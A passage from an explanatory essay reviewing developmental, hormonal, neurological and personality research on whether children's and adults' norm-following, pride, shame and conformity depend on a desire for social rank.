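Michael Lewis, a developmental psychologist, linked the first self-conscious emotions to self-awareness. Between 18 and 24 months, children start to touch a mark on their own face when they see it in a mirror. At about the same age, they start to look embarrassed when they see their reflection or become the centre of attention, often with a coy smile while looking away. Compliments can produce this smile, so it doesn't require a failure or a loss of rank.

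*The expression of self-conscious emotions and their motivational and communicative function* (Nikolić and Hepach, 2026) reviews newer studies that have recorded coy smiles in the first months of life. Babies this young may feel a simple form of embarrassment, or the attention may just overwhelm them. The signs are easier to interpret from the age of three. In one experiment, children aged three to five watched a video of themselves singing and blushed more if an audience was present, which suggests that they already cared what others thought of them.

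Children show fairly clear pride and shame by age three, and possible signs of both before two. Three-year-olds who solve a hard puzzle smile, straighten up and say things like "I did it!" Those who fail an easy one look down and slump. They can react this way without a rival to beat, as we would expect if they cared about meeting a standard or pleasing the adult in the room.

Children can also be proud of helping. In a study that used a depth-sensing camera to measure posture, five-year-olds stood taller after they helped someone, but not after someone else did. Two-year-olds stood taller in both cases, perhaps because they were glad that the person got help. The five-year-olds' posture changed more when two adults were watching. But in the video experiment, children aged three to five showed no more pride with an audience than without one, so it isn't clear when pride starts to depend on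 being seen.

Guilt follows a similar timetable. Three-year-olds did more to repair a block tower when they had knocked it over themselves than when an adult had, while two-year-olds helped about equally in both cases. In another experiment, three-year-olds who had caused damage stayed emotionally aroused, as measured by pupil size, if someone else repaired it.

Nearly all of this research involved Western children. Nikolić and Hepach mention one exception, a study in which Chinese children aged five and six apologised for and repaired harm that members of their own group had caused.

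### Protest when others break the rules

By three, children also try to make others follow rules. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, taught 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds games with invented names. In "daxing", players used a small bat to push a block across a board and into a gutter. The experimenter also tipped the board so that the block slid in, and treated this as a mistake. A puppet then said it would dax, and tipped the board.

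Three-year-olds often told Max that this wasn't how the game went. They did this much less often in a control condition where the experimenter had presented both actions as equally acceptable. Two-year-olds also objected more when Max had made a mistake, but mostly with commands such as "Take the stick!" A command like this could express a personal preference, so it is weaker evidence that the children understood the rule.

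In a second experiment, another 24 three-year-olds learned a game with building blocks. Max then said either that he would play the game or that he would rather build, and in both cases he built with the blocks in the ordinary way. Children protested much more when he had said he would play. They evidently understood that the rule applied only to players, and weren't just objecting to an action they disliked.

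### Agreeing in public and protecting a reputation

Four-year-olds sometimes go along with their peers even when they know the right answer. Haun and Tomasello (2011), in *Conformity to Peer Pressure in Preschool Children*, adapted Asch's experiment for 24 groups of four children. Each child looked at a picture book and had to say whether an animal was the daddy, the mummy or the baby, judging by its size. In each group, one child's book secretly differed from the others', so the other three seemed to give wrong answers. These children were right 97% of the time when tested without this disagreement, but when faced with it they gave the majority's answer on 37.5% of trials, and 18 of the 24 did so at least once.

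In a second experiment with 18 more groups, the child in the minority sometimes answered aloud and sometimes pointed silently so that only the experimenter could see. Children conformed less in private, when only 8 of the 18 went along with the majority, according to Medical Xpress' *Peer pressure in preschool children* (2011). This means they mainly changed their stated answers rather than their beliefs. The majority were children their own age whom they already knew, so deference to adults can't explain the conformity. They may have wanted to fit in or to avoid an argument, and neither would require a wish to rank above the others.

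Other experiments suggest that children don't conform only to look good to others. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* (2016) reports that a majority still influenced six-year-olds a day later. In Haun, Rekers and Tomasello's *Children conform the behavior of peers* (2014), children who had learned one way to do a task switched to their peers' way about half of the time. They switched much more when the peers were still there, but some switched even after the peers had left.

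Five-year-olds behave better when someone is watching. Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello (2012), in *Five-Year Olds, but Not Chimpanzees, Attempt to Manage Their Reputations*, gave 96 five-year-olds a sticker task either alone or in front of an unfamiliar child. Some were one sticker short and could steal it from a sheet meant for another child. They stole in 24% of trials when alone and 4% when watched. Others had a spare sticker they could give to the next child. They gave it in 11% of trials when alone and 28% when watched, a difference just short of statistical significance.

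Fourteen chimpanzees showed no such effect in a similar experiment with food. They stole in 23% of trials when alone and 20% when a high-ranking male was watching, and they helped about equally often in both conditions. Concern for rank evidently isn't enough to make an animal protect a reputation for cooperating, just as it isn't enough to make it follow norms.

Psychologists used to think that children didn't care about their reputations until about age eight, because younger children didn't mention the subject in interviews. Silver and Shaw reviewed the newer experiments in 2018 and concluded that children manage their reputations by age five. *Early Reputation Management* (2018) reports that even three-year-olds were more generous after seeing images of eyes.

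Older children use more elaborate tactics to protect their reputations. According to *The Emergence of Lying for Reputational Concerns in 5-Year-Olds* (2021), five-year-olds who had kept most of their stickers exaggerated how many they had shared. Children of that age do not yet predict that other people will lie for the same reason, but seven-year-olds begin to, according to *Being honest won't pay* (2025).

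### Wanting to be ahead

It is harder to say when children begin to care about their own rank. Thomas and colleagues describe observations in daycare centres, where toddlers give way to children who outrank them and stand up to those they outrank. These rankings can be stable, but they could arise just because the children want the same toys. If Leo always wins the tricycle, Mia may stop fighting him for it without thinking about who ranks higher.

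Children who give something up to stay ahead provide better evidence. Mark Sheskin, Paul Bloom and Karen Wynn reported in 2014 that five- and six-year-olds would accept a smaller reward to make sure another child got less than they did. This is a wish to be better off than someone else, which a wish for more rewards can't explain. But the rewards were material, so the experiment doesn't show that children want to be admired more than others.

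Some children of this age also favour hierarchy between groups. Dolan (2025), in *Social dominance orientation emerges in early childhood independent of parental socialization*, describes research in which children as young as five differed in this preference, and those who favoured hierarchy had less sympathy for lower-status groups. A child could think some groups should rank above others without wanting to rise within her own, so this preference isn't quite a rank motive either.

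### What the order of appearance can prove

The table shows the ages at which researchers have found fairly clear evidence and those at which the signs are weaker or disputed.

| Behaviour | Fairly clear evidence | Weaker signs |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting the larger agent to win | 10 to 13 months | 9 months |
| Embarrassment at attention | 18 to 24 months | First months |
| Pride in success and shame at failure | 3 years | 18 to 20 months |
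| Protest at broken game rules | 3 years | 2 years |
| Protecting a reputation | 5 years | 3 years |
| Paying to stay ahead of another child | 5 to 6 years | Toddlers' contests over toys |

Children protest at broken rules about two years before there is clear evidence that they protect their reputations or give something up to stay ahead. This counts against the causal claim that people learn and keep norms because they care about rank. But it doesn't refute the claim, because experiments can miss a motive that already exists. Detecting protest at three and reputation management at five shows only that protest begins by three and reputation management by five. Both could begin at two. To show that protest comes first, researchers would need convincing evidence that three-year-olds don't care about their reputations, and the experiments with eyes and blushing suggest that they may.

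A child may enjoy her teacher's approval long before she can manage her reputation, which also requires predicting how her actions, such as taking a sticker, will affect what others think of her. So even if reputation management begins at five, approval could still have motivated her to learn rules at two.

The age at which a behavior appears also can't show whether the motive behind it is innate. Puberty comes late but isn't learned, and children learn the names of their toys very early. By five, children have had plenty of time to discover that being first in line brings benefits, so their wish to be ahead may be learned.

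Children keep learning their society's norms for many years after age three, whatever motivates them to follow rules at that age. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* (2026), a study of children in the Congo Basin, notes that differences between societies in how generously children share start to grow at about ages seven to ten.

### Why young children enforce rules

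Three-year-olds correct Max even though his mistake doesn't hurt them, and it isn't clear why. They may care about how their group does things, want him to get it right, or want to look good.

*The emergence of human prosociality* (2014) defends the first explanation, arguing that someone who enforces a convention without being affected by the breach must value the group's ways in themselves. Two other findings support this. The Congo Basin study's review of earlier work reports that five-year-olds protest even at violations that would help them win a competitive game. In Li, Britvan and Tomasello's *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences* (2021), 104 children aged three and a half helped to set up a tea party. They were more willing to give up their own choice of items when someone told them what people conventionally use than when someone told them what she liked.

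But the children may have cared more about accuracy than about the group. Heyes points out that in some experiments they see one adult perform an action once, which is hardly evidence of what a group expects. She suggests that they protest because the puppet's action surprises them and they expect to miss out on approval. Surprise alone can't easily explain why they let Max build with the blocks when he said he would. However, when they protested, Max had said he would dax and then done something else, so they may have corrected him as they would correct someone who called a cat a dog. Researchers could test this by having Max announce that he will play the game the wrong way. His words would then match his action, but he would still be breaking the rule.

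Adults do enforce norms partly to look good. In 2016, Jillian Jordan and colleagues proposed that people punish wrongdoers to show that they can be trusted. In their experiments, people placed more trust in players who had paid to punish someone for selfishness towards a third person, and these punishers were in fact more trustworthy. Players punished less when they could show their good character by helping instead. *How reputation does (and does not) drive people to punish without looking* (2023) supports part of this theory, reporting that people punished more when others could see whether they did.

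A wish to seem trustworthy is not a wish for rank, because everyone in a group can be trusted at once. A desire to be chosen over others would be closer to a wish for rank. *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* (2022) describes an experiment that looked for such competition. People punished and helped more when they were watched, though the increase was larger for helping, and punishers did not try to outdo one another when observers could choose between them. However, *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* (2024) notes that punishment can also show that someone is formidable, which would bring dominance rather than trust.

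Children's reasons may be just as mixed. Paulus (2017), in *How to Dax?*, repeated the daxing test with 82 German children, aged about five on average, and asked them how much they liked to play with one another. Helpful children were more popular, but children who protested at rule-breaking were neither more nor less popular than others, so if they protested to make friends, they did not succeed. Paulus also describes an earlier study in which children who enforced norms more tended to have more control over toys and other resources. This is the best sign that some children use rules to get their way, but that study combined norm enforcement with other behaviour, and bossy children may simply be more willing to speak up.

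Rank may also discourage protest. *Neural computations in children's third-party interventions* (2021) reports that only 16 of 46 children aged three to six protested when an adult did something wrong. Of the 30 who stayed silent, 17 looked uncomfortable or angry, so probably many of them noticed the wrongdoing but didn't dare to object. The study had no comparison group who saw another child do the same thing, so we can't tell whether the adult's rank kept them quiet.

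None of these studies shows what three-year-olds would do if nobody could see them. Researchers could leave Mia alone in a room with a hidden camera and let her play with Max on a screen. If she still corrected him, she probably wouldn't be doing it to look good. If she corrected him only in front of her teacher, researchers could have the teacher praise her and Leo equally, which would help show whether she wanted approval or wanted to rank above Leo.

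## Evidence from hormones, drugs and brain damage

A hormone, a drug or a brain injury may change one motive in an adult who already has the others, and researchers can then see whether those change too. This can help show whether adults need one motive to keep another, which the order in which children acquire them can't show. If the other motives stay the same or change in the opposite direction, this dissociation counts against the mechanism claim, that social emotions and status-seeking come from one brain circuit.

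If the wish for rank and the readiness to conform both grew with a single quantity, such as the strength of one reward, a drug that acted only through that quantity would strengthen both or weaken both. A drug that made people want rank more and conform less would therefore show that the two don't depend on a single quantity alone, but they could still share parts. For example, if the wish for rank is *s* + *a* and the readiness to conform is *s* + *b*, where *s* is the shared part, a drug that adds one to *a* and takes one from *b* moves the two in opposite directions, however large *s* is.

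Experiments measure behaviour, though, and people can change their methods without changing their goals. If Viktor had been agreeing with everyone, hoping to become watch leader, and then went back to shouting, he would conform less but still want the same rank.

### Testosterone and status goods

Biologists have linked testosterone to rank in many animals. *Single-dose testosterone administration increases men's preference for status goods* (Nave, Nadler and colleagues, 2018) tested whether it affects men's wish for status. In the study, 243 men received a gel containing either 100 mg of testosterone or none. About four hours later, they compared pairs of clothing brands, such as Calvin Klein and Levi's, that differed much more in social rank than in quality. Those given testosterone preferred the higher-ranking brands 0.18 standard deviations more strongly.

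The men also read descriptions of six products. Each description came in three versions, emphasizing status, power or high quality. Testosterone made men like a product more only when the description emphasized status, and the effect was 0.28 of a standard deviation.

Status here meant respect and admiration, so the men may have wanted to be admired rather than to outrank anyone. Luxury goods set their owners apart from people who can't afford them, which is some evidence that the men wanted rank. But the descriptions didn't test the two wishes separately. An advertisement for an admired watch that all the neighbours already owned might have done so.

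A smaller experiment found no direct effect of testosterone. Wu, Zilioli and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Testosterone Administration and Digit Ratio (2D:4D) on Implicit Preference*, gave 64 men 150 mg of testosterone or a placebo, then measured how much they would pay for prestigious cars and how readily they associated those cars with positive words. If half the men received testosterone, the experiment had only about a 20% chance of detecting an effect of 0.28 standard deviations, so its result is weak evidence against Nave and colleagues' finding.

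### Testosterone and being watched

In *Testosterone eliminates strategic prosocial behavior through impacting choice consistency in healthy males*, Kutlikova, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether the hormone changes how men behave in front of others. They gave 192 men either 150 mg of testosterone or a placebo. Two hours later, the men repeatedly chose between two symbols and had to learn by trial and error which one paid out 75% of the time and which paid out 25%. They earned money for themselves in some rounds and for a charity in others. Some made their choices in private, and others in front of two women who were introduced as charity representatives and could see their screens.

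In the placebo group, being watched raised the odds of a correct choice for the charity by 43%, relative to choices the men made for themselves. In the testosterone group, the odds fell by an estimated 13%, which could easily be due to chance. Testosterone didn't affect the choices men made for themselves, so it hadn't simply made them careless. The men given testosterone also felt just as watched as those given the placebo.

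Kutlikova and colleagues used a mathematical model to find out what had changed. In the standard form of such models, someone who values one symbol *d* more than the other chooses it with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*τd*)),

where *τ* measures how consistently they act on what they have learned. If *d* is 0.5, a man whose *τ* is 4 picks the better symbol 88% of the time, and a man whose *τ* is 2 picks it 73% of the time. Of the quantities in the model, only *τ* both followed the pattern of the results and predicted how well the men did for the charity. So the watched men who had received testosterone probably hadn't become worse at learning, but made less use of what they learned when the money went to charity.

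If testosterone strengthens the wish for status, as Nave and colleagues found, and also removes the effect of an audience, it may weaken sensitivity to approval without weakening the desire for rank. Kutlikova and colleagues prefer the explanation that men seek rank with or without extra testosterone, but the hormone makes them seek it through dominance instead of submitting to what an audience expects. In support of this, testosterone clearly reduced correct choices for the charity only among watched men who had described themselves as dominant.

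Neither explanation fits the experiment with status goods very well. If the men cared less about others' opinions, they should have been less attracted to products that promised admiration, and if they had turned to dominance, they should have liked the products that promised power.

The explanations make different predictions about what would have happened if the two women had thanked all the men equally warmly, leaving everyone's rank unchanged. The men who received testosterone should have enjoyed the thanks less than the others if testosterone weakens sensitivity to approval, but just as much if it only changes how men pursue rank.

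### Conflicting results and a large trial

An earlier experiment found that an audience had the opposite effect. In *Exogenous testosterone increases the audience effect in healthy males* (2020), Wu, Zhang and colleagues asked 140 men whether they would accept a personal cost so that a charity received money. Men accepted more often when someone was watching, and testosterone increased this difference. Similarly, *Can testosterone modulate prosocial learning in healthy males?* (2023) reports that the hormone improved learning on others' behalf.

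Kutlikova and colleagues suggest that culture may explain the conflict. The men in the 2020 experiment were Chinese students, and in China high status may depend more on self-restraint and concern for others. Testosterone would then strengthen a single desire for status, which men pursue in whatever way works in their culture. This would remove the apparent dissociation, but the explanation is convenient because it could account for either an increase or a decrease in the audience effect. The tasks also differed. The Chinese students decided openly whether to give, whereas the men in the later experiment helped a charity by choosing symbols well.

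*Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences* (Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) also gives a more general reason to doubt testosterone's effects on behaviour. The researchers gave 1,000 men a nasal gel containing either 11 mg of testosterone or a placebo. Half an hour later, the men played games that measured generosity, trust, fairness, competitiveness and willingness to take risks. The results supported none of the nine preregistered predictions. For example, men who had received testosterone chose to compete for their pay only 1.9 percentage points more often than the others (95% confidence interval −4.1 to 7.9).

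One of the nine predictions was directly about status. If testosterone makes men seek status, it should make them less put off when helping a charity costs more, because a costly gift is more impressive. Dreber and colleagues found no sign of this. But the men sat at separate computers, so their gifts would have impressed few people.

The trial makes the results on status goods and audiences less convincing, but it doesn't refute them, since it tested neither and used a different dose and a much shorter wait. Dreber and colleagues treat a result as statistically significant only if its *p*-value is below 0.005, and as suggestive if it is between 0.005 and 0.05. The main results of Nave and colleagues and of Kutlikova and colleagues had *p*-values between 0.02 and 0.05, so they are suggestive by this standard.

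Testosterone may also affect status-seeking only in some situations. *Exogenous testosterone increases status-seeking motivation in men with unstable low social status* (2020), an experiment with 173 men, found that the hormone made men more motivated to compete if they ranked low but their rank could still change.

Few experiments have tested whether testosterone affects norm-following in private. Henderson, Thoelen and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the influence of testosterone administration on men’s honesty*, had 242 men roll a die in private, then paid them according to the number they reported. Testosterone had no significant effect on lying. If testosterone reduces the influence of an audience on generosity, private honesty and public generosity may depend partly on different motives. But these results come from separate experiments, and testosterone may have affected honesty too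 little for the study to detect.

Evidence on whether testosterone makes people less willing to defer to others' opinions is just as uncertain. Live Science's *Testosterone Makes Women More Opinionated in Groups* describes an experiment in which women gave their own opinions more weight in joint decisions after receiving testosterone. In contrast, *Does Testosterone Affect Cognitive Reflection?* reports that in a study of 1,000 men, testosterone reduced confidence in answers to reasoning problems.

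### Oxytocin

Oxytocin, a hormone involved in maternal care and bonding between mates, may produce the opposite dissociation, reducing concern for rank while increasing responsiveness to others. Jiang and Platt (2018), in *Oxytocin and vasopressin flatten dominance hierarchy and enhance behavioral synchrony*, had male macaques inhale oxytocin or salt water, then placed each opposite another monkey for five minutes. Dominant macaques stare, while subordinate ones turn away. When one monkey had inhaled oxytocin, his untreated partner stared for an average of 28 seconds instead of 37. The difference in staring between dominant and subordinate monkeys also shrank, and the pairs coordinated their behaviour more closely.

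However, this coordination isn't conformity. It included returning a stare or quickly turning away from one, so the monkeys may just have become better at communicating who ranked higher. The main experiment also used only seven monkeys. And the hormone doesn't always reduce differences in rank. Jiang and Platt report in *Oxytocin and vasopressin increase male-directed threats and vocalizations in female macaques* (2018) that treated females threatened males more and gained status over them.

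Experiments on oxytocin and human conformity have had mixed results. *Loneliness and social conformity* (Haihambo, Layiwola and colleagues, 2025) reports that oxytocin made people agree more with members of their own group in one experiment, and with outsiders as well in another. In a third, it increased immediate compliance but made people less likely to adopt the group's view as their own. *The Role of Oxytocin in Antisocial Personality Disorders* describes an experiment in which 139 people chose whether to follow an arbitrary rule that cost them money. Those who received oxytocin broke the rule more often, especially if they had a strong need for structure.

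In *The Neuropeptide Oxytocin Enhances Information Sharing and Group Decision Making Quality* (2017), De Wilde, Ten Velden and De Dreu tried to distinguish conforming from learning. They gave 114 people oxytocin or a placebo and had them solve a murder mystery in groups of three. Some clues went to everyone and others to only one member, and each group had to combine them to identify the culprit.

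| Result | Placebo | Oxytocin |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the discussion about clues only one member had | 34% | 49% |
| People who changed their minds | 32 | 31 |
| Changes of mind towards the right suspect | 56% | 81% |
| Groups that chose the right suspect | 47% | 74% |

Only 26% of the oxytocin groups started with a majority in favour of the right suspect, so following the majority would have led most of them to the wrong one. People who received oxytocin changed their minds about as often as the others but more accurately, as if they were responding to better information. But the difference in groups' final answers wasn't statistically significant, and nobody measured whether oxytocin made people care less about rank.

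### Serotonin and dopamine

Altering the activity of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, has changed monkeys' social rank. In *Serotonergic mechanisms promote dominance acquisition in adult male vervet monkeys* (1991), Raleigh, McGuire and colleagues removed the dominant male from each of 12 groups and treated one of the two remaining males. Males given drugs that increase serotonin activity became dominant, and those given drugs that reduce it became subordinate. The males that rose in rank also became friendlier with females, whose support probably helped them. The drugs may therefore have raised their rank by making them more sociable, without strengthening any desire for status.

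Rank may also affect serotonin. *Sex influences the effects of social status on socioemotional behavior* notes that subordinate female macaques have less binding at one type of serotonin receptor in parts of the brain. A serotonin difference between dominant and subordinate animals therefore can't show whether the difference or the rank came first.

In *Serotonergic intervention affects both social dominance and affiliative behaviour* (2002), Tse and Bond gave 20 healthy volunteers the antidepressant citalopram for two weeks and a placebo for another two. While taking citalopram, the volunteers seemed less submissive to their flatmates and cooperated more in a game. This is some evidence against theories in which people become assertive by caring less about others. But citalopram also treats anxiety, and a less anxious person may find it easier both to speak up and to cooperate.

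The most relevant evidence on dopamine, another chemical messenger, concerns conformity. In *Modulation of social influence by methylphenidate* (2012), Campbell-Meiklejohn, Simonsen and colleagues gave women a drug that increases both dopamine and noradrenaline, and found that it made them more likely to change their ratings of strangers' faces to match other people's. Dopamine helps people learn from many kinds of reward, so this might reflect better learning from feedback rather than a stronger wish for approval. The experiment didn't measure desire for status.

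### Damage to the frontal lobes

Brain damage can disrupt self-conscious emotions without removing them. In *The Regulatory Function of Self-Conscious Emotion* (2003), Beer, Heerey and colleagues studied five people with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes. When asked to tease someone they hardly knew, these patients teased inappropriately, yet felt proud of how they had behaved. Their emotions no longer fitted the situation and would have encouraged them to do the same again.

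A later experiment by Beer and others helps to explain why. Patients with similar damage told a stranger much too intimate things. They knew what people normally consider appropriate, but didn't realise they had gone beyond it. When they watched a recording of themselves, they became embarrassed. So they apparently still cared how they came across, but they had trouble noticing their mistakes as they made them.

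Patients with damage in a neighbouring area can usually still recognise rank. In *Dominance Attributions Following Damage to the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2004), Karafin, Tranel and Adolphs asked 15 such patients to judge people's dominance from photographs and film clips. The researchers expected them to do badly, but their judgements were broadly normal. The patients did make less use of age and sex when judging faces. Together with Beer's results, this suggests that people can lose much of the normal control of self-conscious emotion while still recognising who ranks above whom. However, the two studies tested different patients, and the ability to recognise rank doesn't show that a person wants it.

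Frontotemporal dementia, a disease that destroys tissue in the frontal and temporal lobes, causes a more general loss. People with the disease may shoplift, make crude remarks or touch strangers. In *Self-conscious emotion deficits in frontotemporal lobar degeneration* (2006), Sturm, Rosen and colleagues startled patients with a loud noise. Healthy people often look embarrassed after they jump. The patients had similar physical reactions to the noise but showed fewer signs of embarrassment, so the disease hadn't dulled all their emotions equally.

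This could mean that norm-following and embarrassment depend on some of the same brain tissue. It doesn't show whether either depends on a wish for rank, because Sturm and colleagues didn't measure that wish. Someone who has stopped caring what others think may have stopped caring about rank too.

*Double dissociation of social functioning in frontotemporal dementia* (2003) came closer to separating the motives. Rankin, Kramer and colleagues asked relatives to describe patients' personalities before and after the illness began. Patients with mainly frontal lobe damage became much less assertive and somewhat colder, while those with mainly temporal lobe damage became much colder and somewhat less assertive. Assertiveness and warmth therefore seem to depend partly on different brain areas. But relatives had to describe the patients' earlier personalities from memory. Also, an assertive person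 may not want high rank, and a cold person may still follow norms.

### What shared brain activity can show

Brain scans provide the main evidence that approval and rank have something in common. In *Processing of Social and Monetary Rewards in the Human Striatum* (2008), Izuma, Saito and Sadato showed people descriptions of themselves, supposedly from strangers. Flattering descriptions and winning money both increased activity in the striatum, a region deep in the brain involved in learning from rewards. In *Know Your Place* (2008), Zink, Tong and colleagues had people play a simple game alongside supposedly better and worse players. Seeing the better player increased activity in part of the striatum more than seeing the worse one did.

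However, seeing someone of higher rank is different from gaining rank, and may not be pleasant. The striatum also responds to important or surprising things, so the players may simply have paid more attention to their superiors. Zink and colleagues interpret some of the activity this way.

A rise in rank and a compliment could both activate the striatum without satisfying the same motive. Money and conforming to a group both activate it too, but this doesn't show that people want money only because they want to conform. Scanners also measure small blocks of tissue that each contain huge numbers of neurons. If one set of neurons in a block responded to approval and another to rank, the scan would look the same as if a single set responded to both.

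A rough calculation shows that if approval and rank both activate the striatum, this is only weak evidence that they satisfy a single motive. Suppose we initially consider one motive and two equally likely. We might put the probability of the overlap at 95% if there is one motive, and still at perhaps 85% if there are two, because so many rewards activate the striatum. Finding the overlap then multiplies the odds in favour of a single motive by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, which raises its probability from 50% to only 53%.

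Changing either approval or rank while keeping the other constant would be more informative. If everyone in Izuma's experiment had learned that the strangers described all the participants in equally flattering terms, the compliments would have brought approval without any gain in rank. If the striatum had still responded, it would be hard to explain that response as pleasure at ranking above the others.

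## Personality traits that separate rank-seeking from concern for others

Drugs and injuries change people's motives, but people also differ in these motives to begin with. If pride, shame and norm-following needed a strong rank motive, people with a weak one should feel little pride or shame and break rules freely. If a strong rank motive were enough to produce all three, the most ambitious people should also be among the most scrupulous.

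### Honesty-humility

People high in honesty-humility, one of the six broad traits in the HEXACO model of personality, have little interest in status. The psychologists Lee and Ashton divide the trait into four facets in *The HEXACO Personality Inventory*. Sincere people don't flatter others to get favours, and fair people don't cheat or steal. People high in greed avoidance care little about wealth, luxury or signs of high status. Modest people don't think they deserve special treatment.

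People who score high on honesty-humility treat others more fairly than average. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) combined 770 studies of economic games, with about 152,000 participants. In one of these games, the dictator game, a player divides money with another person, who has to accept the split. The correlation between honesty-humility and the amount given was 0.26, across 43 samples. For the wish for power it was −0.16, and for psychopathy −0.19. These effects are small, and a correlation of 0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in giving. But if a wish for rank made people fair, the wish for power should correlate positively with giving.

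High scorers also lie less when nobody can catch them. Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, reanalysed 16 studies with 5,002 responses. Participants typically tossed a coin or rolled a die in private and earned money, usually €5, if they reported a winning result. If *p* is the chance of really winning and *d* is the share of people who would claim to have won regardless, the share who report a win is

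*d* + (1 − *d*)*p*.

If 65% of people claim to have won a fair coin toss, *d* is 0.3. People higher in honesty-humility had lower odds of being willing to lie (odds ratio 0.53). An odds ratio of that size would reduce a 30% chance of lying to about 19%.

Fairness is distinct from kindness. *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms* links honesty-humility to dividing money fairly and compassion to compensating the victims of unfairness. *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* compared the dictator game with a "generosity game", in which players could increase a partner's payoff at no cost to themselves. People high in honesty-humility gave more than those low in it in the dictator game, but not in the generosity game.

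The second result makes the games weaker evidence about rank. A player who wanted to be ahead of others should have kept the partner's payoff down, especially when raising it brought the player no benefit. Low scorers didn't do this any more than high scorers. They seem to have kept more in the dictator game because they wanted the money, not because they wanted more than their partner.

### A trait partly defined by indifference to status

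People high in honesty-humility care little about status, as expected, since two of the trait's four facets partly measure this. *Assessing the Shared Facets of Honesty-Humility and Machiavellianism* suggests that interest in status may be part of what connects low honesty-humility with manipulativeness and similar traits. Horsten, Moshagen and colleagues compared low honesty-humility with the "Dark Factor", which is meant to capture what all such traits have in common. Low honesty-humility predicted pretentiousness better than the Dark Factor did, but the Dark Factor added information about empathy.

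A short calculation shows how far two facets can shape the result for the whole trait. Suppose we put the four facets on the same scale and add them up, and that each pair of facets correlates at 1/3. The total then correlates with any other measure at

(*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + *r*₄)/√8,

where each *r* is one facet's correlation with that measure. If greed avoidance and modesty each correlated with status striving at −0.5, and sincerity and fairness didn't correlate with it at all, the total would still correlate with it at −0.35.

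By the same formula, if sincerity and fairness alone produced the correlation of 0.26 with giving, each would have to correlate with giving at about 0.37. If all four facets contributed equally, each would need only 0.18. Thielmann and colleagues analysed the trait as a whole, so their figures don't show which is true. Among related traits, greed correlated with giving in the dictator game at −0.15, while integrity, which is closer to sincerity and fairness, correlated with it at only 0.02. Integrity did correlate at 0.20 with how much players returned to someone who had trusted them with money. So sincerity and fairness alone probably don't explain all the results.

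The link with honesty is also partly built in, because the fairness facet is about cheating and stealing. But the definitions don't guarantee that the facets go together. Psychologists identified the trait by studying the words people use to describe personality, and found that in many languages words such as "honest" and "sincere" cluster with "humble" and "modest". If people followed rules mainly to gain rank, we might expect those who care most about status to follow them most carefully, so fairness would tend to go with greed rather than with its absence.

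Someone who believes that norm-following depends on rank could reasonably reply that ambition gives people a reason to keep rules in public, where it helps their reputation, and a reason to break them in private, where they can gain by cheating. Private coin-toss experiments remove only the first reason. They show that people with little interest in status can be honest without an audience, but they don't show that ambition makes people less honest when others are watching.

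### A weak motive may still be enough

Someone who isn't especially interested in status may still have some interest in it. Norm-following could require a little concern for rank without increasing as that concern grows, in which case comparing people with weak and strong status motives would not reveal that requirement.

The games also measure conduct, which is a poor guide to pride and shame. Thielmann and colleagues found that people prone to guilt behaved more generously and cooperatively across all the games (0.22), about as strongly as people high in honesty-humility did (0.20), while proneness to shame made little difference (0.07). Two traits that predict behaviour this weakly may be uncorrelated with each other, so these figures don't show that people high in honesty-humility feel more guilt than others.

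Pride would be easier to test directly. Psychologists could give a hard puzzle to people with very different levels of status striving, tell each of them privately how well they had done, and plot their pride against their striving. If pride were proportional to the rank motive, it would approach zero as striving did. If pride didn't need the motive, it would stay well above zero even at zero striving. However, someone with the lowest score on a striving questionnaire may still have some rank motive.

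### Seeking dominance with little remorse

Psychopathy is a combination of callousness, manipulativeness, impulsiveness and lack of remorse, and people can have it to different degrees. Semenyna and Honey linked it to dominance-seeking in 2015, and Jonason and Ferrell linked it to a desire for power in 2016. So people can want power without feeling the guilt that makes others hold back, which means a strong rank motive evidently isn't enough to produce guilt.

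Here too, the result partly reflects how psychopathy is measured, because the tests count lack of remorse as a symptom. The tests cover shame less, so the case that psychopathic people lack shame is weaker. In a sample of 164 people, Lee and Ashton (2004) also found a correlation of −0.72 between psychopathy and honesty-humility, so each accounts for about half of the variation in the other. But of the four facets of honesty-humility, psychopathy goes mainly with low sincerity and low fairness, whereas narcissism goes with low modesty and low greed avoidance, so psychopathy is not simply a strong interest in status.

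In *The dominance, prestige, and leadership account of social power motives*, Suessenbach, Loughnan and colleagues (2019) developed separate measures of the dominance motive, a desire to make others do what one wants, and the prestige motive, a desire for admiration and respect. We need to measure them separately to see which kind of rank-seeking goes with indifference to others. The table shows how each motive correlated with other measures among 400 people.

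| Measure | Dominance motive | Prestige motive |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing reputation | 0.19 | About 0.55 |
| Wish for affiliation | 0.33 | About 0.55 |
| Wish for intimacy | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| Agreeableness | −0.34 | No clear link |
| Verbal aggression | 0.54 | No clear link |
| Helping | 0.04 | 0.19 |

People who want dominance like company but have no special wish for close relationships. People who want dominance often want prestige too, so Suessenbach and colleagues also looked at what was unique to each motive. In that analysis, a stronger dominance motive was associated with less desire for intimacy, and only the prestige motive still predicted fear of losing one's reputation. Among another 939 people, those with a stronger dominance motive said they cared less about harm to others, while those with a stronger prestige motive said they cared more.

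These respondents took no psychopathy test, so we can't read the table as a profile of psychopathic people. But it does show that in ordinary people the wish to control others is only weakly related to the fear of losing their good opinion.

People's stated morals only partly matched their behaviour. Suessenbach and colleagues gave 550 people the chance to donate some of their £1.20 payment to charity and add their names to a list of the top 15 donors. People with a stronger prestige motive were more likely to donate, and people with a stronger dominance motive were less likely to, once the researchers controlled for the overlap between the motives. But among those who donated, people with a stronger prestige motive didn't give more. The list ranked donors by the share of their payment they gave, so anyone who wanted to come top had a reason to give more. People with a stronger prestige motive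 apparently wanted to be seen as donors, and cared less about outranking other donors. This analysis was exploratory, though, and the researchers never ran a planned comparison with private donations.

### Reputation and rules in autism

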